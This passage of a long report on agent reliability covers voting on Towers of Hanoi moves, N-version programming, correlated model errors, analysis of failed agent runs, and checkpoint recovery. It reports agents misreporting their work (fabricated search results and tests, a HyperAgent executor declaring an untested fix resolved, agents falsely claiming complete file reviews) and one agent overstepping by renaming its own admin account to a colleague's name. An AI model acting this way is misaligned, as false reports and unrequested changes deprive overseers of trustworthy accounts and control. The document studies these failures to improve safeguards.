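The cheapest option, gpt-oss-20B, makes 16 times as many errors as gpt-4.1-mini, but its tokens cost an eighth as much, and requiring twice the vote lead makes up for the errors. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so the difficulty came almost entirely from the number of moves rather than the size of the position. The team still chose gpt-4.1-mini for the full run of more than three million calls because the service that hosted gpt-oss-20B was less dependable.

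Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 nearly halved gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, but a lower temperature can also make voting less useful, which the cost table doesn't show. Voting works because repeated samples differ. At a temperature of zero, repeated calls would give nearly the same response, so ten votes would provide little more information than one.

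The team checked for this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, and found no move that failed both times. But this check could miss moves that are prone to errors. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would contain about 22 errors. Even if a move that had failed once had a 10% chance of failing again, 45 times the average rate, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no repeat. And a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including any particular bad move among the million.

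### The full run and step 10,241

The full run used k = 3 and reached the end without an error. The chance of that was about 99% under the independence assumption. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third vote, as the theory predicts. The simpler rule, where the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have got every move right.

A single perfect run is limited evidence of reliability on other tasks, because zero errors in about a million decisions is compatible with a true error rate of up to nearly three per million. The evidence is stronger for this puzzle because its solution has only one path. A second run would go through the same million positions, and the votes at each are already recorded.

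Those votes were not fully independent. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such double errors when they counted long and badly formatted responses. Discarding these responses removed much of the excess. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one long response, the model wrongly concluded that three moves were legal, went back and forth over which of them was the "only" legal one, and ran out of tokens partway through its answer.

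Few responses ran that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, and k stayed at 3. Discarding them helped by reducing errors that occurred together. Earlier in the project, the researchers had used a parser that repaired broken formatting, which produced more double errors than the strict one. Repairing a malformed answer hides a sign that the reasoning behind it has gone wrong. If a fraction v of responses passes the checks, the cost is multiplied by 1/v, an increase of about 11% when one response in ten fails.

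The closest call came at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. Disk 2 lay on top of peg 2, and the correct move was to put it on peg 1, where disk 13 stood alone. In the sample responses for the two competing wrong answers, the model read peg 2's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The responses gave different resulting positions, one with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and one with it on top. The harness compares positions as well as moves, so it counted these as separate answers, which split the votes for the same mistake. If those votes had gone to a single wrong answer, the correct answer might have had more difficulty winning.

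Both wrong answers passed the format check, because each position contained all 20 disks. A legality test in a few lines of ordinary code would have rejected them. Meyerson and his co-workers wanted to measure what a language model can do without tools, so it made sense to leave the test out of their experiment. There would be little reason to leave it out of a working system, because the code would not misread a list as the model tends to.

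### A wrong answer that the model prefers

Step 10,241 was hard, but the right answer was still the most common. Suppose that at one step in a million, on average, the model is most likely to give a particular wrong answer. Voting will then usually select that answer, and a larger k makes this more likely. If the right answer gets 30% of the votes, the wrong one wins 93% of the time at k = 3 and 99.98% of the time at k = 10.

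Let b be the share of such steps. The chance that a task of s steps contains none of them is about $e^{-bs}$. If b is one in a million, this chance is 35% for the 20-disk puzzle, and increasing k can't raise the chance of finishing much above that. A 95% chance would require fewer than one such step in 20 million.

Steps where the model is usually right but inconsistent also need many votes. If the right answer gets 60% of the votes on average and one wrong answer gets the rest, voting until one answer leads by three selects the wrong answer 23% of the time. Reducing that to 1% requires a lead of 12.

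An average error rate hides differences in difficulty between steps. Suppose one step in a thousand is a coin toss between a right and a wrong answer, and the rest go wrong once in 2,000 votes. The average error rate is still about one in a thousand, but the expected number of steps where the first two votes are both wrong is about 250, compared with one if all steps were equally hard. The task is hopeless, because it contains about a thousand coin tosses that voting can't improve. The chance that two votes are both wrong is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate from step to step.

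Meyerson and colleagues call correlated errors an open question. They suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, or adding noise to it, so that one unlucky phrasing can't make every vote wrong. This might well have helped at step 10,241. It would not help the factory assistant that retrieves a superseded manual page, because every vote would be based on the same page and would very likely repeat it. This is a common-cause failure, and a unanimous vote would make the instruction look better supported than it is.

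### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers met the same difficulty with programs that people had written. In 1977 Algirdas Avižienis and L. Chen described N-version programming. Several programmers or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. Unlike a recovery block, the method needs no acceptance test. Avižienis hoped that combining versions that had not undergone verification and validation testing might make reliable software cheaper. MAKER's use of low-cost models revives that hope in another form.

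The method depends on versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. Each version had to pass 200 typical inputs. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more, generated to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic use.

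Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But the programs failed on the same inputs so often that the researchers rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that they failed independently.

Voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.004%, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been around 0.00015%, more than 20 times lower. An engineer who relied on the independence formula would have been right to expect voting to help, but would have greatly overestimated the gain.

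Avižienis and several of his former students at UCLA objected to the experiment over the next few years, and Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics mainly claimed that better methods would have removed the shared faults. In a UCLA study with Honeywell, six teams had written flight-control software under strict rules, and testers had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

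Knight and Leveson replied that this count was the wrong measure. A voter compares outputs, so its reliability depends on whether versions fail on the same input, which the UCLA study had not tested. In their own experiment, many coinciding failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and different programmers made different mistakes on them.

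The critics also objected that the programmers were students, that the specification ran to six pages while UCLA's had 64, and that 200 acceptance tests seemed too few. According to the reply, the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and the 200 inputs only screened versions for the experiment. The specification was short because it left out all advice on design. UCLA's prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which pushed the teams towards similar programs.

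Contact between the programmers doesn't explain the result either. Some of them worked 3,000 miles apart and had never met, yet every set of correlated failures involved versions from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none.

Another objection was to how the experiment counted failures. It counted a group of three versions as failing whenever at least two failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voter would notice such a disagreement and that only matching errors produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no result has also failed, since otherwise a program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. Both positions are reasonable. Joseph's count is the better guide to safety where stopping is safe,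 because the system can stop when the voter detects a disagreement. The stricter count is the relevant one for an aircraft in flight, which needs an answer.

The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA group under David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently. Voting in threes lowered the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, roughly twice the rate that independence would give. Shared failures therefore did much less damage than in the earlier experiment. This fits the conclusion of the group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, that the benefit depends on how independently design faults cause failures.

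Knight and Leveson rejected independence for only one application and advised against using the method in crucial systems whose safety analysis assumed it. Nobody can confirm the assumption at the level of reliability that such systems need. American aviation rules allow a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, and a single copy would take more than 100,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify the independence assumption in this range and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The same limit applies in a milder form to the two runs on 10,000 Hanoi moves.

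Cost was the other obstacle, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models now write code cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, notes that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. If a single model writes all the versions, though, there is less reason to assume they are independent than there is for programs written by strangers 3,000 miles apart.

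### Do different models fail differently?

An obvious remedy is to let different models vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much diversity this would add. Using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, they counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

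On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance.

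Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a panel of judges from the best models available.

The reason for this agreement is uncertain. A question with one tempting wrong option will produce agreement even between models that have nothing else in common. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on right answers that are marked wrong, and these cases make up a growing share of their recorded errors as real mistakes become rarer. Why a wrong answer is tempting hardly matters for voting, because a majority can form around it anyway. A mistaken key would matter, because it would make good models' failures look more alike than they are.

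The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how often their wrong answers match but not how often both models err at the same time. A vote among three models is vulnerable to both problems.

The names and vendors of two models are a poor guide to whether they make different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would get little protection from the second model.

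Shared errors also weaken gates that use a model as the judge. When Kim's group used one model to grade the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The inflation was often largest for models from the same company as the judge.

These results concern single answers to exam questions, which are quite different from the work agents do. The experiments in which agents built on one model failed together are closer to that work. Pan and colleagues class this "correlation failure" as a failure of the network rather than of any agent in it, and they recommend preserving dissent among the agents and using something independent of them for verification. They also cite a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that, without new information from outside, a chain of agents that delegate to one another can do no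 better than an ideal central decision-maker with the same information. Voting can average out a model's random errors, but it can't supply a fact that none of the voters has.

### What the puzzle supplied

Towers of Hanoi gave MAKER several advantages that most tasks do not, including a complete plan. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. Cognizant likewise describes the result as the "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work.

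Some follow-up work has kept this advantage. *LEAD* (2026) adds a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces must swap places along a row, but its prompts still contain the optimal strategy. It does relax the step size. In one of its baseline methods, the model makes as many moves as it can in one reply, then starts afresh from the position it has reached.

The steps were also small and self-contained. Three short lists describe the whole position, so a call doesn't need the history. By contrast, a maintenance technician who takes over a half-finished repair needs to know what a colleague has already tried, which parts are on order and why somebody closed a valve. Nobody has a complete list of what the technician would need to be told, and voting can't make up for information that every voter lacks.

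Voting was also easier because the harness could check whether two positions matched exactly. Three correct work instructions for replacing a seal, by contrast, will probably differ in wording, and a strict comparison would treat them as three different answers. The harness would then need another model to judge which ones mean the same thing, and that model makes errors of its own.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step in this direction with multiplication. In a more general version of MAKER, some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and further agents solve the pieces and choose how to recombine them. With enough votes, this system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is progress, because the researchers no longer supplied the decomposition. But each multiplication still has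 a single correct answer, and the agents that choose between proposals all use the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, so they could share errors of the kind Kim's group found in judges.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses methods from the theory of error-correcting codes to study when local checks can repair gaps across a whole network. It counts MAKER as an example of the architecture it recommends, a deep task with cross-checks at each stage, but says the match is only structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random samples while the theory assumes checks that settle a claim with certainty. The theory also assumes that a failing agent leaves a gap and never asserts something false, which is close to the fail-stop property. It therefore does not cover debates between models, whose messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

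Finally, no move had any effect outside the computer. The harness could request 18 answers to step 10,241 and discard 17 of them, at a cost of about two cents. An agent that orders parts can't place the same order three times, but it can vote on a proposed order and send the winner once, with an idempotency key so that retrying after a dropped connection doesn't create a duplicate. The vote covers the decision to order but not later failures, such as the supplier shipping the wrong part or the confirmation never arriving.

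## Evidence left unused in 95 failed agent runs

Gates and votes check one step at a time. In a long run, an agent carries its beliefs from step to step, and a wrong belief can survive many correct steps before anything visibly goes wrong. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs from the first wrong step to the final failure. In most of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared well before the end, but the agents did not act on it.

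### Eighty-one turns of waiting

One run outside the 95 shows the whole pattern. It comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed a web address for the repository and another for a wiki, then ran two web searches, but did not find the repository. Then it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

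From then on, the agent answered all 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to change the directory instead of searching it. The lasting error was the agent's belief that it had asked Alex. The message window showed Mike's name and the directory showed the duplicate, but no step compared either with that belief. Wang and colleagues suggest setting a rule at the start that this task may not change the directory, checking that a message's recipient is the person it addresses, and limiting identical waiting turns, after which the harness calls in a person. Restoring a checkpoint of the agent would not have reversed the account's renaming, because the chat system is outside the agent.

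### The runs and the form

The 95 runs come from two public collections. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions. Fifty-eight come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The other 126 come from teams of role-named experts that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question. The CaptainAgent teams ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they are much weaker than current agents.

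The other collection accompanies MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues that sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 modes, such as "step repetition" and "incorrect verification". Wang's sample contains 29 Magentic-One runs, 59 CaptainAgent runs and 7 runs from the MAST collection.

For each run, the annotator filled in a form with 38 fields. The most important ones cover:

- **Origin:** the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, with its step and its kind.
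- **Spread:** the steps at which agents reused the wrong state, and whether it passed into plans, messages or outside systems.
- **Contradicting evidence:** any earlier observation or message that conflicted with the error, and whether an agent used it, acknowledged it without acting, never mentioned it or never saw it.
- **Detection and response:** who flagged a problem, what followed, and whether that removed the wrong state.
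- **Controls:** every type of control that would have seen the error and could have acted on the affected state. A separate field records whether a return to the agent's state from before that fault would have saved the run.

A fresh instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and annotated it. Wang and colleagues report no human agreement figures. Their sample isn't random, because they worked through the collections in batches and stopped when the budget ran out. They also left out seven runs longer than 200,000 characters.

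Three experts in Zhang's group had marked the "decisive error" in every Who&When run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their labels provide a partial check on Claude's. The step Claude identified as the origin of the failure was within one step of the experts' choice in 52 of 88 runs. The rate was 66% on the short CaptainAgent runs, though a random guess in a nine-step run would be that close about 30% of the time. It was 45% on the longer Magentic-One runs, where a random guess would rarely be that close.

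Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than the experts did in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption and the experts' decisive step only acted on it. Claude placed it later in 11 runs. Wang and colleagues checked those 11 by hand and found that in most of them the agents had repaired the error the experts chose, and a different error caused the failure.

### Early faults and late symptoms

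In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. The failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one case 126 steps later. Of the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, where an agent made up a fact, a search result or a check. In some of these, an agent gave a tool a placeholder, such as dummy text instead of a Google Maps key, and the tool reported success. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team of experts a garbled or substituted task, so they never saw the real question.

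The MAST labels describe how a run failed but don't show these differences. Claude assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. A verifier can catch an invented fact by checking its source, but to catch a correct answer to the wrong question, it needs to see the original request.

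MAST's labels are also somewhat uncertain. Its three annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but that figure covers only 15 runs. A language model labelled the full set of 1,642.

Agents rarely acted on contradicting evidence. Such evidence was present before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), and in 32 of those it was already there when the fault entered. Agents used the evidence in seven of the 68 runs and had it but didn't act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, it was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

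An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The system responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, Magentic-One's orchestrator detected a loop and changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in another form.

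The study found no full repairs, but its design made a count near zero almost inevitable. It includes only failed runs, and the annotator had to choose a fault whose consequences reached the failure. If a response had fully removed the wrong state, the run would probably have succeeded or the annotator would have recorded a different fault. We also cannot conclude from the 72% figure that unused evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, because successful runs might contain just as much of it.

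### What successful runs do differently

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes successful runs for comparison. It covers 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models and three harnesses, and 610 of the runs succeeded. Claude drafted the labels, but people read each run and decided every label.

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which nobody observed a recovery, but the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to commit its work.

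Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

This supports the idea that using evidence matters more than having it, although the comparison exaggerates the gap. Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before a run became unrecoverable. Successful runs never reach that point, so their agents have the whole run to respond. Many failed runs became unrecoverable before the first signal appeared, so no response from their agents could count.

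### What repair is worth over 100 steps

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much repair can change the outcome of a long run. At each step the run is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an error that agents could still repair. Let q be the probability that a clean run becomes contaminated at the next step, r the probability that agents repair a contaminated run, and b the probability that a contaminated run fails for good. If $c_t$, $x_t$ and $f_t$ are the probabilities that a run is clean, contaminated or failed after t steps, one more step gives

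$$c_{t+1}=(1-q)\,c_t+r\,x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=q\,c_t+(1-r-b)\,x_t,\qquad f_{t+1}=f_t+b\,x_t.$$

The values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 are illustrations, not measurements. If agents never repair anything, a run is still clean after 100 steps with probability 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. It may also be contaminated but not yet failed, which has probability

$$q\,\frac{0.97^{100}-0.95^{100}}{0.97-0.95}\approx 6.2\%.$$

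Together these give an 11% chance that the run hasn't failed, and more than half of those surviving runs contain an error.

Now suppose that agents repair a contaminated run with probability 0.25 at each step. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and it recovers first with probability r/(r + b), which is five in six. Only one contamination in six is now fatal, so a clean run's risk of picking up a fatal error falls from 3% per step to about 0.5%. The same calculation for other repair rates gives:

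| Chance of repair per contaminated step (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 73% |

Even a 5% chance of repair nearly triples survival. Halving the rate of new errors without any repair would have about the same effect, but may require a much better model.

Errors are harder to repair in real runs than in the model, which treats old errors as no harder to repair than new ones. In the failed coding runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts lasted 12. If the chance of repair falls as an error ages, finding it quickly helps more than the table shows.

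Errors also seem to make further errors more likely, which the constant q ignores. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose file edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. (Part of that drop may simply reflect harder edits.)

### Controls that could have reached the error

For each of the 95 runs, Claude listed the controls that would have seen the error and could have acted on it, and marked one as the most direct. The main results are:

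| Control | Runs reached | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the worker didn't use | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

The judge ranks first, at 74% of runs, because the transcript usually contained the contradicting evidence, and another reader could have found it there without any new tool or source. A judge that saw only the final answer would not have had this advantage, and one built on the same model as the worker might make the same errors.

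Checkpoints come last in the table because it counts only controls that could have detected the error, and a checkpoint detects nothing. Restoring the agent's own state would still have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the wrong state had spread to places that a local restore doesn't reach.

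All of this is Claude's judgment about what would have happened. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place, and the coding study suggests that a real judge would do much worse than 74%. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the opening part of 600 runs, cut at various points, and asked whether each run had already become unrecoverable. The model's positive answers were correct 82% of the time. But it identified only 18.2% of the unrecoverable cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements, and it rarely gave advance warning.

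That test was harder in some ways than reading a finished transcript for contradictions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, adding the requirements raised the share of errors caught from 3% to 22% among those in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement. A judge can't detect a broken rule it hasn't been given, which is one reason to fix the task contract at the start and show it to the judge.

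### Where a stored fact came from

Provenance was the most direct control in 20 runs, mostly because of the fabrications. A system with provenance records where each stored fact came from. In the simplest version, the harness rejects any claim without a source. Wang and colleagues would also record the source's version, the time of the observation, how certain it was and which conclusions depend on it. When a fact changes, the system can also withdraw the conclusions that depend on it. In the factory, when the manual is revised, the system would mark every work instruction based on the old page as out of date.

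A model also has to keep these details when it shortens its notes, because a careless summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". Something similar happened in a run from the MAST collection. HyperAgent, a system with a planner and several specialised agents, was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where one slider stopped other controls from responding. Its executor ran a test script that opened a window and waited for someone to move the slider by hand. The only output was a message about fonts. The executor still reported that the problem "has been resolved", and ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner stated that the fix had been tested, then ended the task.

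Wang and colleagues propose tying every claim that a test was run to an execution record that the planner reads directly. The harness should write that record, because an agent that can invent a test result can also invent a source for it. A claim with a genuine source can still be wrong, as with the superseded manual page.

### False reports of finished checks

The planner's mistaken claim is an example of a common problem that newer models also have. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on file-review jobs such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers asked each agent in the prompt to report how it had scoped its review, and they did not deliberately break any tools. They then compared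 the report with a log of what the agent had read, leniently counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

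Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, at 77%, but unlike the false claims, their admissions gave the user a reason to look again.

The rates don't apply to everyday work. The researchers used only five scenarios, which they made large and interconnected because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that family of models. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but did not test this.

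In Zhao's coding runs, agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of that fabrication began at or after the point where the run had become unrecoverable. So it mostly concealed failures that had other causes. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, at least 10 of 32 reviews recorded agents that had not carried out verification as instructed. Some had claimed that all checks passed when checks had failed or the necessary tools were missing.

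In a file review, the harness already has a log of the files the agent opened, so a stage gate can compare it with the list of files requested and reject the report if the agent skipped any. This check needs no judge, but it shows only that the agent opened the files, not that it understood them.

When a second model reviews the work, the harness also needs evidence about the reviewer. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) requires proof that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable response and came from a different provider. In a synthetic test of such a harness, a review cancelled while its process was shutting down could still count as complete.

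### Answers that no agent gave

Harnesses can also produce false results. In the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the orchestrator had sent its model a routine request to update the record of progress, and the provider's content filter had rejected it. Each time, the error ended the loop, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

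A search of the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs found that the filter had ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and none of the CaptainAgent runs. This finding doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness issued an answer of its own. The provider's error message was a clear signal to stop, like the halt of a fail-stop processor, but the harness turned it into a silent failure.

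The crash also casts doubt on the expert labels. In 21 of the 25 runs, the experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browsed the web. By their definition, correcting that agent's mistake should have led to success, but the run might still have failed if the filter had ended it anyway. Wang's results have a related weakness, because 55% of the Magentic-One runs in their sample ended in an answer from the harness. If those runs had continued, some agents might have used the evidence they had ignored.

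Deciding which agent or step to blame is hard even without such crashes. Zhang and colleagues report that their three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. When language models did the same task from the complete logs, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

### Blaming components over many tests

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) collects statistics over many runs, which avoids the problem of explaining a single one. It also works when nobody knows the correct output. It runs a system on an input, changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter much, such as adding fog to a photograph, and runs the system again. Each component has a rule for how far its output may change. An object detector, for example, must not report new objects in the foggy picture.

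The system fails a test if any component breaks its rule. The failure contribution of component i is the share of failed tests in which that component deviated:

$$FC_i=\frac{\text{failed tests in which component } i \text{ deviated}}{\text{all failed tests}}, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}.$$

The second formula scales the contributions so that they add up to 1. If the factory assistant fails 200 tests, and the retriever deviates in 150 of them and the generator in 100, their contributions are 0.75 and 0.5, and their shares of the blame are 60% and 40%. Both deviate in 50 of the tests, and the generator may do so only because the retriever passed it different documents. The score still counts those tests against the generator, so it measures association more than cause. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their traces record observed dependencies, not true causal ones.

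They applied the method to a vision system for railway vehicles, in which an object detector calls on separate classifiers to read signs and signals. The detector had the highest score under every type of image corruption they list. The scores are puzzling because properly scaled shares would add up to 1. Under fog, the scores of the three components that ran (0.45, 0.30 and 0.10) add up to 0.85, and under changes of brightness the total is 1.05. The published values may be unscaled or follow some other rule.

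Chowdhury and D'Souza tested vision and text-recognition systems, not language agents, and made every run deterministic so they could match the steps of the two versions. An agent that samples its words at random may take different steps even when the question hasn't changed. To use the method on agents, a team would first have to measure how much the outputs vary between runs on the same question, and then count only the changes beyond that.

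## Restoring an agent after it has acted on the world

Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Most of those agents were answering questions, so they had changed little outside themselves. If an agent has paid invoices or sent emails, restoring its state doesn't undo those actions. It can also cause new harm, because the restored state has no record of them.

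Many agent frameworks can restore some saved state, and *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares what different systems save. Frameworks such as LangChain save the conversation, intermediate results and progress through the workflow. Sandboxes such as E2B, which isolate the commands an agent runs, also save files and running processes. Neither kind of checkpoint includes remote services, so after a restore an agent's local report may not match the database it describes.

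### One transfer that becomes two

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The model writes a transfer request with a new random reference. The bank pays Bob and confirms.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, and a malformed response crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The reference and the bank's confirmation both came later, so the agent has lost them.
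5. The model sees an instruction to pay Bob and no sign that anyone has done so. It writes the request again, with a different reference.
6. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that reference and pays Bob another $500.

The bank, the framework's restore and the model all worked correctly. The failure occurred because the checkpoint covered the agent's memory, but the transfer took place outside it. The mistake isn't visible in the bank's records, which show two ordinary transfers, each with its own reference.

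Zheng's group tested this on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without a checkpoint. With only 10 restored runs, the true rate of double payment could be as low as about 70%. The comparison also does little to identify the cause, because an agent that nobody restores has no reason to pay again. An ordinary program restored the same way would be a better comparison. If it drew its random reference after the checkpoint, it would also pay twice, because it would normally draw a different reference after the restore.

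### Outputs that nobody can take back

Researchers faced the same problem long before agents, when they moved from recovery blocks to groups of processes that exchange messages. A 2002 survey by Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson describes two main approaches. In the first, the processes save checkpoints, often coordinating them so that the restored states are consistent with each other. In the second, each process also logs unpredictable events, such as the messages it receives. After a crash, it starts from its last checkpoint and replays the log to return to its earlier state. This works only if the process behaves deterministically between logged events.

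Neither scheme can undo effects on the outside world. For example, a cash machine can't take back the notes it has handed out. This is the output commit problem. Before a system releases an output, it has to make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. It usually does this by writing the log to permanent storage.

In the example, the framework sent the request to the bank before the reference the model chose was saved. If the harness had stored the complete request first, it could have resent it unchanged after the crash.

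### Where the key comes from

Suppose a program sends a bank a request to pay $500 under the idempotency key 7f3a and gets no reply. It repeats the request with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it returns the stored result; otherwise it pays now. The program can retry without determining whether the network lost the request or the reply.

This protection works only if the receiver supports keys. *RetryBench* (2026) notes that the guarantee from Stripe, the payment company, also depends on how long Stripe retains keys and whether the parameters match. Stripe rejects a request that repeats a key with different parameters, so an agent that keeps the key but changes the payment's description from "June rent" to "Rent for June" may get an error. The rejection prevents a double payment, but the agent still has to find out what happened.

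A language model may rewrite a request even at a temperature of zero, since rounding differences in the hardware can change its choice of words. How well a key protects against this depends on where it comes from:

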